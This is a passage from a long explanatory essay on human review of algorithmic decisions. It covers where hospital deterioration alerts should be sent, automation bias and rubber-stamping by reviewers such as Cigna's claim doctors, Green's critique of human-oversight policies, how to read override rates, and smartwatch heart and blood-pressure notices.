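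The same product can still be useful in a well-designed process. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, an account by people who introduced the Epic system at one hospital, describes a trial in which about 600 emergency patients received either standard care or standard care plus the warning system. The alerts went to pharmacists. Patients received antibiotics sooner, and after five months the hospital decided it would be unethical to withhold the system from anyone. The implementers were judging their own project, and trials that stop early for good results tend to exaggerate the benefit. But alerting pharmacists makes sense because they can help get a late antibiotic to the patient.

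TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, sends alerts to the treating clinicians, who can confirm or dismiss each one. In the main 2022 study, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if their clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than if the clinicians took longer or never confirmed it. This is limited evidence that the alert caused the difference, because clinicians may confirm more quickly when the diagnosis is obvious or the department is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances without the software.

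Randomised trials avoid that problem. In one from 2014, Marin Kollef and colleagues tested automated alerts sent to a rapid-response team with no separate reviewer. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's design was more rigorous than their own. They report that its patients left hospital sooner, but that deaths and intensive care admissions did not change. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

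The CONCERN trial, published in April 2025, is the strongest evidence for direct delivery. Its model analyses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as how often and when they assess a patient, whereas many warning systems rely on vital signs and laboratory results. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient checks on him more often and writes more in the record, sometimes before his vital signs change. But doctors moving between wards often have no time to read those notes, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. CONCERN uses the record-keeping patterns to calculate an hourly risk score and shows it to the whole care team.

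Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the score or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a statement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which led the trial, adds that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods and shortened the average stay by more than half a day. Patients in units using the score were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care.

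At Kaiser, intensive care admissions fell. The opposite results may reflect what each programme offered after a warning, since Kaiser gave physicians a protocol for treating patients on the ward and a route to palliative care. Intensive care admissions are a poor measure of whether an alert system works, because an extra transfer may mean that staff acted in time or that they moved someone unnecessarily.

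Newer work has not compared the two placements directly. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, includes two studies that compared having a tool with not having it. One evaluated CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert for general medical wards in Canada, using 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to units without alerts. The other compared 94 nursing homes that had an AI feature in their electronic records with 124 that had the same records without it. On the Canadian wards, charge nurses also consulted the risk information when deciding which nurse should look after which patient, a use of direct alerts that a central reviewer could not easily replace.

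However, delivering an alert directly doesn't guarantee that the person at the bedside decides what to do. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. In response, the charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room immediately, so the computer's suggestion reached him as an instruction from a colleague.

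### Placement, model, staffing or lead time?

| System | Who receives the output first | Study design | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse | Staggered rollout at 19 hospitals | Relative risk 0.84 within 30 days of the alert |
| Sepsis Watch | Rapid-response nurse, who phones the physician | Before-and-after comparison planned | None given in the launch report |
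| Kollef and colleagues' alerts | Rapid-response team | Randomised trial | No change |
| TREWS | Treating clinicians | Prompt confirmation compared with late or none | Fewer with prompt confirmation |
| CONCERN | Whole care team | 74 randomised units | 0.55% against 0.95% in hospital |

The Kaiser and CONCERN results are close in absolute terms. Escobar and colleagues estimated that the Kaiser programme avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible hospital stays, with a range from 1.2 to 4.8, and the CONCERN figures imply about four per 1,000. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days while CONCERN counted deaths in hospital, and Kaiser's patients were more likely to die to begin with. But the results don't support the idea that a hospital must screen alerts to save lives, and CONCERN, which had no reviewer, was the better-designed study.

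The model and its alert threshold account for much of the difference in alert burden, before any person is involved. Lakshman, Gopal and Khurdi (2025), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, examined continuous monitoring of 905 ward patients in Bengaluru, 38 of whom deteriorated. The system produced about 15 alerts per patient, 13,502 in total, in the last 24 hours before each patient's discharge or transfer to intensive care. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients who deteriorated, but also 664 of the 867 who did not. An older scoring system, simulated on the same patients, produced 342 alerts and flagged only 18 of the 38.

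The older score had a sensitivity of 47%, close to that of Kaiser's model. Kaiser kept its alert volume low partly by accepting that the model would miss half of deteriorating patients. The Bengaluru system produced too many alerts for a remote nurse to read one by one at a reasonable cost, or for a ward nurse to give each much attention. Both placements of the human depend on first reducing the number of alerts.

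Staffing may explain much of Kaiser's success. Each hospital had about two alerts a day and a rapid-response nurse always on duty, which allowed nearly 12 hours of nursing time per alert, although the nurse also visited other high-risk patients. The experiments on alarms found that people kept checking unreliable alarms when they could see the evidence and weren't too busy, and the nurse's job met both conditions. She might have responded just as well if the alerts had come directly to her. Two alerts a day would be unlikely to wear her out, so the case for screening them is weaker at Kaiser than at a hospital with no dedicated responder.

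How long a review can take depends on how far ahead the model warns. Kaiser's model warns of deterioration over the next 12 hours, so a three-hour response uses a quarter of that time. Duke's model predicts four hours ahead, so a nurse who takes two hours to reach a physician uses half. About two thirds of the patients Duke's nurses had to call about already met the criteria for sepsis, which left no warning time. Screening therefore suits Kaiser's alerts better than Duke's, regardless of the nurses' skill.

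Two advantages probably do come from the placement itself. The Duke interviews suggest that physicians pay attention to a colleague on the phone when they would dismiss a pop-up. A remote nurse can also check hours later that someone has acted. A hospital could get the later check without the initial phone call by sending the alert directly to the rapid-response nurse and having a remote nurse follow up only when there is no response. That would avoid the delay before delivery and leave the remote nurse fewer charts to read.

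Kaiser could test the effect of screening alerts first by sending a random half of its alerts through the remote nurses and the other half straight to the rapid-response nurse, keeping the model, threshold and staffing the same. With 16,000 alerts a year and 30-day mortality of about 16%, a one-year trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a mortality difference of 1.6 percentage points, if we ignore that some patients trigger more than one alert. That difference is less than half the benefit that Escobar and colleagues estimated for the whole programme. They lacked the technical means and the approval to randomise individual patients in their own study, but noted in 2020 that doing so had recently become technically feasible.

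## When does a reviewer inside the system stop reviewing?

The remote nurses in Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor programme appear to do useful checking, but they handle few alerts and have time to read each chart. Some other backend reviewers spend only a second or two on each output, while others read carefully and still let the machine's mistakes through.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things, taken from earlier research, that a person needs to oversee a system effectively: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An operator can grant the power to intervene in a job description, but the other three depend on the day-to-day work.

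### Following the machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, she follows the system's wrong advice. A backend reviewer can make both. She may approve a wrong flag, or approve an AI-drafted letter without noticing that it leaves out something important, since nothing in the draft draws attention to the gap.

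Experience gives limited protection, as the mammogram experiment showed. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a review in which wrong machine advice raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. Training helps a little, but Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

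Anchoring often has the same result through a separate mechanism. People who see a suggestion first tend to start from it and adjust too little, whether or not they trust its source. A reviewer who reads "reject" before she opens an application has a conclusion in mind before she has seen any evidence. Green points to experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Backend reviewers rarely work in that order, since the flag is usually why they were given the case.

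### What a written rationale adds

Many operators give reviewers an explanation with each recommendation, hoping it will help them spot bad reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. They recruited 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real submissions to a health equity competition and decide which were good enough to go on to the next round.

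The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or seeing the same recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission when they had AI help. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which a screener could check against the application. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible to this effect as other screeners.

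A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions and reports that people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but adding rationales did not improve decisions further. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a 2026 revision finds that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales rejected more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. "Better" here means closer to the panel's view, which is itself an opinion about early-stage ideas.

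The versions agree that a rationale makes people more compliant but not more accurate. This may be partly because GPT-4 produces both the recommendation and the rationale by generating plausible text, and the rationale isn't a record of how it reached the recommendation. A wrong recommendation can therefore come with a rationale that sounds as good as one for a right recommendation.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown its rationale. These screeners may have already disagreed and looked for support. Or they may have been diligent people who checked the facts in the rationale, which they couldn't do with a judgment about originality or promise.

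### Errors in a draft that reads well

Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients are also backend reviewers, since the patient sees nothing until the doctor sends the message. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. As PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes, each doctor received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Although the doctors were qualified to write the replies themselves, between 13 and 15 of the 20 (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to a summary by epocrates.

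More than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, so the doctors had not grown careless after a long run of correct ones. But no real patient was waiting. Doctors might read more carefully if one were, or less carefully at the end of a full clinic. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. This is only mildly reassuring, because the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and a doctor can cut the pleasantries from a draft and still leave in a wrong dose.

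### When errors are rare

A better model makes a reviewer's job harder in one respect, because she sees errors less often. If she reads 48 outputs a day and one in 20 is wrong, she sees two or three errors a day, which remind her what errors look like. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees one about every 21 working days, and everything else she reads carefully was already fine.

An employer has trouble paying a reviewer to stay alert when errors are rare. Suppose careful reading takes her one more unit of effort per case than skimming, and her employer can tell the difference only when she catches an error. For careful reading to be worthwhile, her reward for each error caught must be at least 20 units when one output in 20 is wrong, and at least 1,000 when one in 1,000 is. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research that also concludes that the pay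 needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then rationally accept occasional failures from an unsupervised system, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A researcher interviewed by the HBS AI Institute proposes inserting deliberate errors to keep reviewers attentive.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need, or never acquire it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that if AI takes over the routine work junior staff used to learn from, an organisation may end up with people who use AI outputs fluently but can't tell when the outputs are wrong. This is a prediction about product development teams, but it would apply to any operator that recruits its reviewers from people who once did the task by hand.

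### Quotas and closed files

Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. That allows less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline grades or on the mistakes they thought the AI was likely to make.

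At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors had far less time. The company's PxDx system checked the test or treatment on a claim against the diagnoses Cigna accepted as reasons for it. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if each claim had taken ten minutes.

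PxDx was simple matching software, not a learned model, and Cigna defended it as a way to speed up routine payments for treatment that patients had already received. But the doctors generally signed without opening the patient's file. Even a conscientious doctor could not have found a good medical reason for an unusual test that way, because the reason would have been in the file. Time pressure and missing information are hard to separate in practice, since a reviewer with a second per case has no time to read a medical record.

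In 2024 ProPublica reported that Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said her managers cared more about speed than about getting decisions right. If a manager measures only the number of cases completed, a reviewer who stops to investigate looks like a poor worker.

### The price of disagreeing

Reviewers also stop disagreeing when it is harder or riskier than agreeing. At Polish employment offices, clerks interviewed job seekers and entered their answers into a computer, which assigned each person one of three profiles that determined what help the office could offer. The interview often gave the clerk information that the computer lacked. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. Lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective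 discouraged them from making changes.

Some agencies require extra work to override a recommendation. Green mentions rules that require written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, including in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. These rules sensibly discourage careless overrides and leave a record, but they also mean that a tired screener can finish a case at once by agreeing, while disagreeing requires her to write a paragraph and persuade her boss. Requiring a sentence of justification either way would reduce that difference.

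The risks to the reviewer's reputation are unequal too. If she follows the system and it is wrong, she has made the same mistake as the system and may never hear about it, but if she wrongly overrides it, there will be a record that she rejected the right answer.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. His argument runs as follows:

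1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person is involved. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".
2. People can't reliably do what any of these policies ask of them.
3. The condition therefore fails to prevent the errors and biases that made people worry about the algorithm in the first place.
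4. Because the condition looks like a safeguard, it makes agencies and the public more willing to accept a flawed system.
5. It also moves the blame for harm from the leaders and vendors who chose and designed the system to frontline staff, who have little control over it.

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a token signature. Green finds that when people do exercise discretion, they often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions have overridden recommendations to release defendants and detained them, and judges have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defines "meaningful" input. A common suggestion is to explain the algorithm, but this can make people trust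 wrong recommendations more.

Green also gives a structural reason to expect human review to fail. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. He argues that if the court was worried about the tool's accuracy, it should have examined the tool.

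The second step is too strong as a general claim. Much of the evidence concerns judges and police officers, who act on the output themselves, so it counts against decisions at the point of action as well as backend review. Some of the judges' overrides may also have been better than they look, because pretrial risk scores omit considerations that judges must weigh. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight and says how much is an open empirical question.

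The fourth step depends on what an agency would do without the requirement. If it would abandon a flawed system, the reviewer's presence does harm by keeping the system in use. If it would run the system with nobody checking, even an inattentive reviewer may prevent a few mistakes. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

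Green points out that the shift of blame would happen even if reviewers were reliable, because it concerns who answers for the design. Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the two researchers who described the nurses' repair work at Duke, had already named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

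Green gives a later example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so nearly all the investigations it prompted would start from the wrong person. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief had chosen to give them such unreliable leads.

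The threat of blame makes reviewers more careful only about mistakes that come to light. A wrongful arrest can end up on national television, but when a patient pays a wrongly denied bill, the reviewer usually gets no sign that anything went wrong.

### Where human judgment has added something

In Allegheny County, a technical fault once caused the child welfare tool to show staff incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had said, so they had reason to doubt a score even without knowing about the fault.

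Radiologists also have independent evidence because they can read the scan themselves. The World Economic Forum describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. That implies about 570 correct overrides out of roughly 640. The radiologists caught hundreds of confirmed blood clots that the tool alone would have missed. Their override record is impressive, but the article doesn't report how many of the tool's errors they accepted.

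*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse most clearly in decision tasks, and relatively better when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image. Combining the two tended to improve on both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI alone was more accurate.

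This is awkward for backend review, because operators usually install an AI where they expect it to outperform their staff. The experiments suggest that people often can't tell which of the AI's outputs are wrong. Most of them predate current language models, but a 2025 experiment with law school admission questions supports the same conclusion. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's help raised people's accuracy by 10%. But when the experimenters made the model wrong half the time, people with its help scored 4% lower than the model alone.

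The MIT Solve experiment fits less neatly, since it found that screening with bare recommendations was better than unaided screening. But unaided screening is an easier comparison than the AI running alone. An operator deciding whether to employ reviewers needs to know whether they improve on the AI alone, and the experiment doesn't show this because it didn't include that condition.

### Reading an override rate

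Operators and regulators often look at how frequently reviewers override the system, since this rate is easy to collect. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement between reviewers and the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the override rate means little unless we also know how often the system is wrong.

Suppose three insurers each use software to approve or deny 10,000 claims, and reviewers at each override 200 decisions (2%). The software is wrong on 2% of claims at insurers A and C and on 20% at insurer B. Reviewers at A and B are right in nine out of ten overrides, like the radiologists. Reviewers at C meet an override target by picking claims at random.

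| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 180 | 180 | 4 |
| Overrides that create an error | 20 | 20 | 196 |
| Errors that reviewers accept | 20 | 1,820 | 196 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,840 | 392 |

At insurer A, a 2% override rate reflects excellent work. Reviewers at insurer B have the same rate and are just as accurate when they disagree, but they accept 91% of the software's errors. If they have the time and the files to do better, they are negligent. Insurer C would make fewer mistakes without reviewers, which can happen when a company treats frequent agreement as suspicious and rewards people for disagreeing.

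The missing information is in the decisions that reviewers accepted. If a second person at insurer B correctly decided 50 of those claims without seeing the software's answers or the first reviewer's, she would find about nine errors. At insurer A, she would probably find none. At ten minutes a claim, the check takes a little over eight hours.

The same caution applies to the Polish clerks. Their override rate of under 1% would be about right if the system were wrong in under 1% of cases. Their lack of time and fear of supervisors are better evidence that their review was inadequate.

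## What can the person affected judge that a reviewer cannot?

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County could catch wrong risk scores because they had information about the family that the tool did not have. The person affected by a decision often knows even more. A cardholder knows whether she made a payment, but an analyst at the bank may only be able to find out by asking her.

### The case for asking her

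The affected person's knowledge is valuable mainly because it doesn't come from the model's data. A customer who bought three phones abroad at midnight remembers buying them, even if the purchase looks like theft in the bank's records. She makes mistakes too, such as not recognizing a purchase because the shop charged her card under an unfamiliar company name, but these have little to do with whatever misled the model.

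She also knows her own aims and circumstances. The bank's 9% threshold for blocking a card came from average losses of 10 units for a missed fraud and 1 for a wrongly blocked card. A customer at home with a second card might lose only 0.2 units from a wrongful block, which puts her threshold at about 2%. A traveller who needs her only card to pay for a hotel might lose 5 units, which puts hers at 33%. To treat each woman correctly, the bank would have to learn a good deal about her situation that she already knows.

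John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Researchers can test that claim by counting errors. He also argued that others may not overrule a competent adult merely for her own good, even if they would choose better. Someone who accepts this second argument may want the cardholder to decide even where an analyst would make fewer mistakes. The second argument applies only to decisions that mainly affect the person deciding.

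A flag she can ignore also does less harm when it is wrong, which is why the bank could send texts on much weaker evidence than it needed to block cards. And no stranger has to read her data. Kaiser's remote nurses open a patient's chart to check an alert, whereas Apple's high-blood-pressure feature scores pulse signals on the watch, combines the scores on the phone and shows any notice to the wearer, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary (2025). A bank's text protects her privacy less, because the bank already holds her payment records and she only avoids having an employee look through them.

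### "Did you make this payment?"

The bank's question works because it is about something the cardholder did or didn't do herself. In the example of 100,000 payments, 8% of flags were correct, but cardholders rejected 63 fraudulent payments and only 20 honest ones. After a rejection, the probability of fraud is 63 in 83, or 76%, far above the 9% the bank needs to block a card. Among the flagged payments that cardholders let through, it is 27 in 1,006, or just under 3%, well below that threshold.

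This works when a thief has used the card without the owner's knowledge, but not when a fraudster persuades the owner to pay. He might phone her, claim to work in the bank's security department and tell her to move her savings to a "safe" account before criminals reach them. When the bank asks whether she made the payment, she can truthfully say yes. He can also tell her beforehand to expect the bank's message and confirm it, so that the check makes his story more believable.

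In this case, the bank has the useful private information. The customer knows that she sent the money but is wrong about who will receive it. The bank may be able to see that the receiving account is a week old and has taken large payments from several strangers.

Suppose fraudsters have coached the victims in a third of the 90 flagged frauds, and every coached victim confirms the payment. If the other cardholders still reject 70%, the texts stop 42 frauds instead of 63, and total losses rise from about 440 units to about 650. A reviewer who can see the receiving account's history could do much better on those 30 cases. The reviewer could also phone customers and ask who told them to pay, although a well-coached victim may have a false explanation ready. For payments to a new recipient, a bank would learn more by asking customers whether anyone has told them to move their money than by asking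 whether they made the payment.

### Notices about heart rhythm

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. It can come and go, and many people who have it notice no symptoms. A watch can detect an irregular pulse and notify its wearer, but she often can't tell from how she feels whether the notice is right.

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reported the Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded. Over eight months, 419,297 people who said they did not have atrial fibrillation joined through an iPhone app. Participants received a notice and a telemedicine appointment if the watch software identified possible atrial fibrillation. The researchers then mailed them an electrocardiogram (ECG) patch, which records the heart's electrical activity, to wear for up to a week.

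Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 participants (0.52%) received a notice. Only 450 returned a patch with usable data, and 34% of those patches showed atrial fibrillation. The other 66% may not all have been false alarms, because people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notice, when an episode might have ended. When the watch produced another notice while a participant was wearing the patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at that moment in 84% of cases. That is the study's positive predictive value, but it comes from people who had already received one notice, so first notices may be less accurate.

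Perez and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't show that the notices led to diagnoses people would otherwise have missed. Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues have since shown this in a randomised trial called EQUAL, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026). They enrolled 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. After six months, doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of those with a watch and 2.3% of those with standard care. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *EQUAL* (2026), reports that 12 of the 21 patients diagnosed in the watch group had no symptoms.

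In EQUAL, clinicians rather than the wearer judged the watch's ECG recordings. Patients made a 30-second recording when they felt symptoms or received a notice, and two cardiac nurses read it within 24 hours, as TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* describes. The nurses discussed suspicious recordings with a cardiologist, who made the treatment decisions. Of 37 patients with a recording first labelled as atrial fibrillation, 20 had it. All diagnosed patients started drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, so the review may have spared some of the other 17 an unnecessary risk.

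The median patient sent 21 recordings. If the average was similar, that protection required the nurses to read about 4,600 recordings, or 230 for each of the 20 patients. The trial was too small to show whether earlier diagnosis prevented strokes.

Wearers still know things that help interpret a reading, such as what they were doing, how much they exercise and how they feel. A cardiologist in FOX 13's *Smartwatch Health Alerts* says that a high pulse is more worrying in someone watching television than in someone on a rollercoaster. In The Journal's *Your smartwatch may know your heart rate, but it's not your doctor*, another cardiologist says that a resting pulse in the 40s may be normal for a person who exercises regularly. But FOX 13 also describes Aaron Shaffer, an active 23-year-old whose pulse fell to the low 40s while he slept. He was more tired than his friends, so he took the readings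 to a doctor, and tests led to a diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Fitness, the usual explanation for a low pulse in an active young man, would have been the wrong one. Shaffer knew he was unusually tired, but he needed a doctor and a sleep test to find out why.

### Notices about high blood pressure

In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure (hypertension) in 30 days of pulse data. The watch doesn't measure blood pressure. It tells the wearer that she may have hypertension. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) reports that the watch also encourages her to measure her blood pressure at home for a week and consult her doctor.

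Apple (2025) tested the feature on 1,863 people with no earlier diagnosis, who also took readings at home with an ordinary arm cuff. Of the 585 people whose readings showed hypertension, 241 received a notice, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 whose readings did not, 1,179 received no notice, a specificity of 92.3%. The false-positive rate was therefore 7.7%.

How often a notice is correct depends on who wears the watch. Researchers led from the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania used American survey data to estimate how common hypertension is among adults who haven't been diagnosed with it. Their estimates, reported in University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026), are 14% for adults under 30 and 45% for those aged 60 and over. The results below apply Apple's accuracy figures to 1,000 people in each group.

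| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Correct notices | 58 | 185 |
| False notices | 66 | 42 |
| Share of notices that are correct | 47% | 81% |
| People with hypertension who get no notice | 82 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension without a notice | about 9% | 34% |

For a young wearer, the notice is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. For an older wearer, a notice is worth taking seriously, but its absence offers little reassurance, since a third of people her age who receive no notice have hypertension. The real gap between the groups may be narrower than the table shows, because Apple found fewer false notices among people under 60, although the feature also missed more of their cases.

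More than half of the 99 false notices in Apple's study went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but below the cut-off for hypertension, and they may benefit from the warning. But wearers keep the feature on for longer than 30 days. In a separate study of 187 people without hypertension, 86.4% received no notice over six 30-day periods, according to the FDA, so almost one in seven received at least one false notice.

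The wearer can't feel high blood pressure, just as she can't feel many episodes of atrial fibrillation. But she can check the notice at home with a cuff, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments could check their alarms, and no nurse has to read her results first.

### What a notice sets off

Many wearers act on a notice they could easily dismiss. In the Apple Heart Study, 57% of the 1,376 notified participants who answered a survey had contacted a health provider outside the study, even though the study offered its own appointment.

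Some people also worry about the alerts they receive. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure data*, 26 of 76 people who had reported irregular heartbeat alerts described mild anxiety about them, and six described moderate anxiety. Most of these alerts came from home blood pressure monitors, not watches, and the group included only people who contacted the researchers, so the figures may not apply to watch wearers in general. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches are Associated with Decreased Perceived Physical Well-being* links smartwatch alerts to a decline in how people rated their physical health, with a larger decline among those who received more alerts. The association appeared for correct alerts as well as false ones, so better accuracy alone might not remove it.

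A watch can lead to more treatment without obvious benefit. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* covers 16,320 patients already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Over 90 days, those with wearable devices had about the same pulse rates as similar patients without them but used more health care, especially procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to correct the rhythm. People who buy such devices may already be keener on treatment, which could explain the extra care.

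The costs become large when a company sells millions of watches. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that 560 million people use watches that can detect an irregular pulse and that 0.8% of them receive a notice. A week of ECG monitoring for everyone notified would total 31 million days. Health systems or insurers would pay for this, and trained staff would have to read the recordings. Because of cost and limited access, clinics already give many stroke patients less monitoring than experts recommend, although doctors find atrial fibrillation in 15% to 24% of such patients. A healthy 40-year-old who responds sensibly to her notice may therefore use a monitor that a stroke patient needs more.

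High-blood-pressure notices create a similar burden. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* reports that about one million people are expected to receive a notice in the first year. If 71% of notices are correct, as in Apple's study, about 290,000 of those people don't have hypertension. If 57% of that group contact a doctor, they would need about 165,000 consultations, or 41,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The true number may be lower, because people who answer surveys are probably more diligent than average and a week of normal cuff readings may reassure some wearers before they book an appointment.

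A company that counts only the seconds a wearer needs to dismiss a notice will therefore set its threshold too low. Apple chose a threshold that favoured fewer false notices over catching more cases, and it missed 59% of people with hypertension. Johnson and colleagues suggest moving some of the checking back to the watch. The watch would prompt the wearer to record an ECG, software would analyse it, and only recordings with a suspected rhythm problem would go to a clinic.

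### People who can't use the choice

One objection is that many people lack the knowledge to decide. Scott Braunstein, a doctor quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Are Health Trackers Making Us Healthier, or Just More Anxious?*, says many alerts his patients bring in come from movement or a badly fitting watch, and that patients often can't tell these from early signs of illness. The review *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* warns that older people and people with little experience of digital devices may struggle to interpret an alert. Even health professionals report difficulty reading ECGs from consumer watches.

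But the recipient doesn't always need to interpret the notice. The next step in the high-blood-pressure notice is to take a week of readings, which requires a cuff but no knowledge of how the model works. An operator that can't offer such a simple next step has a weaker claim to have left the recipient a real decision.

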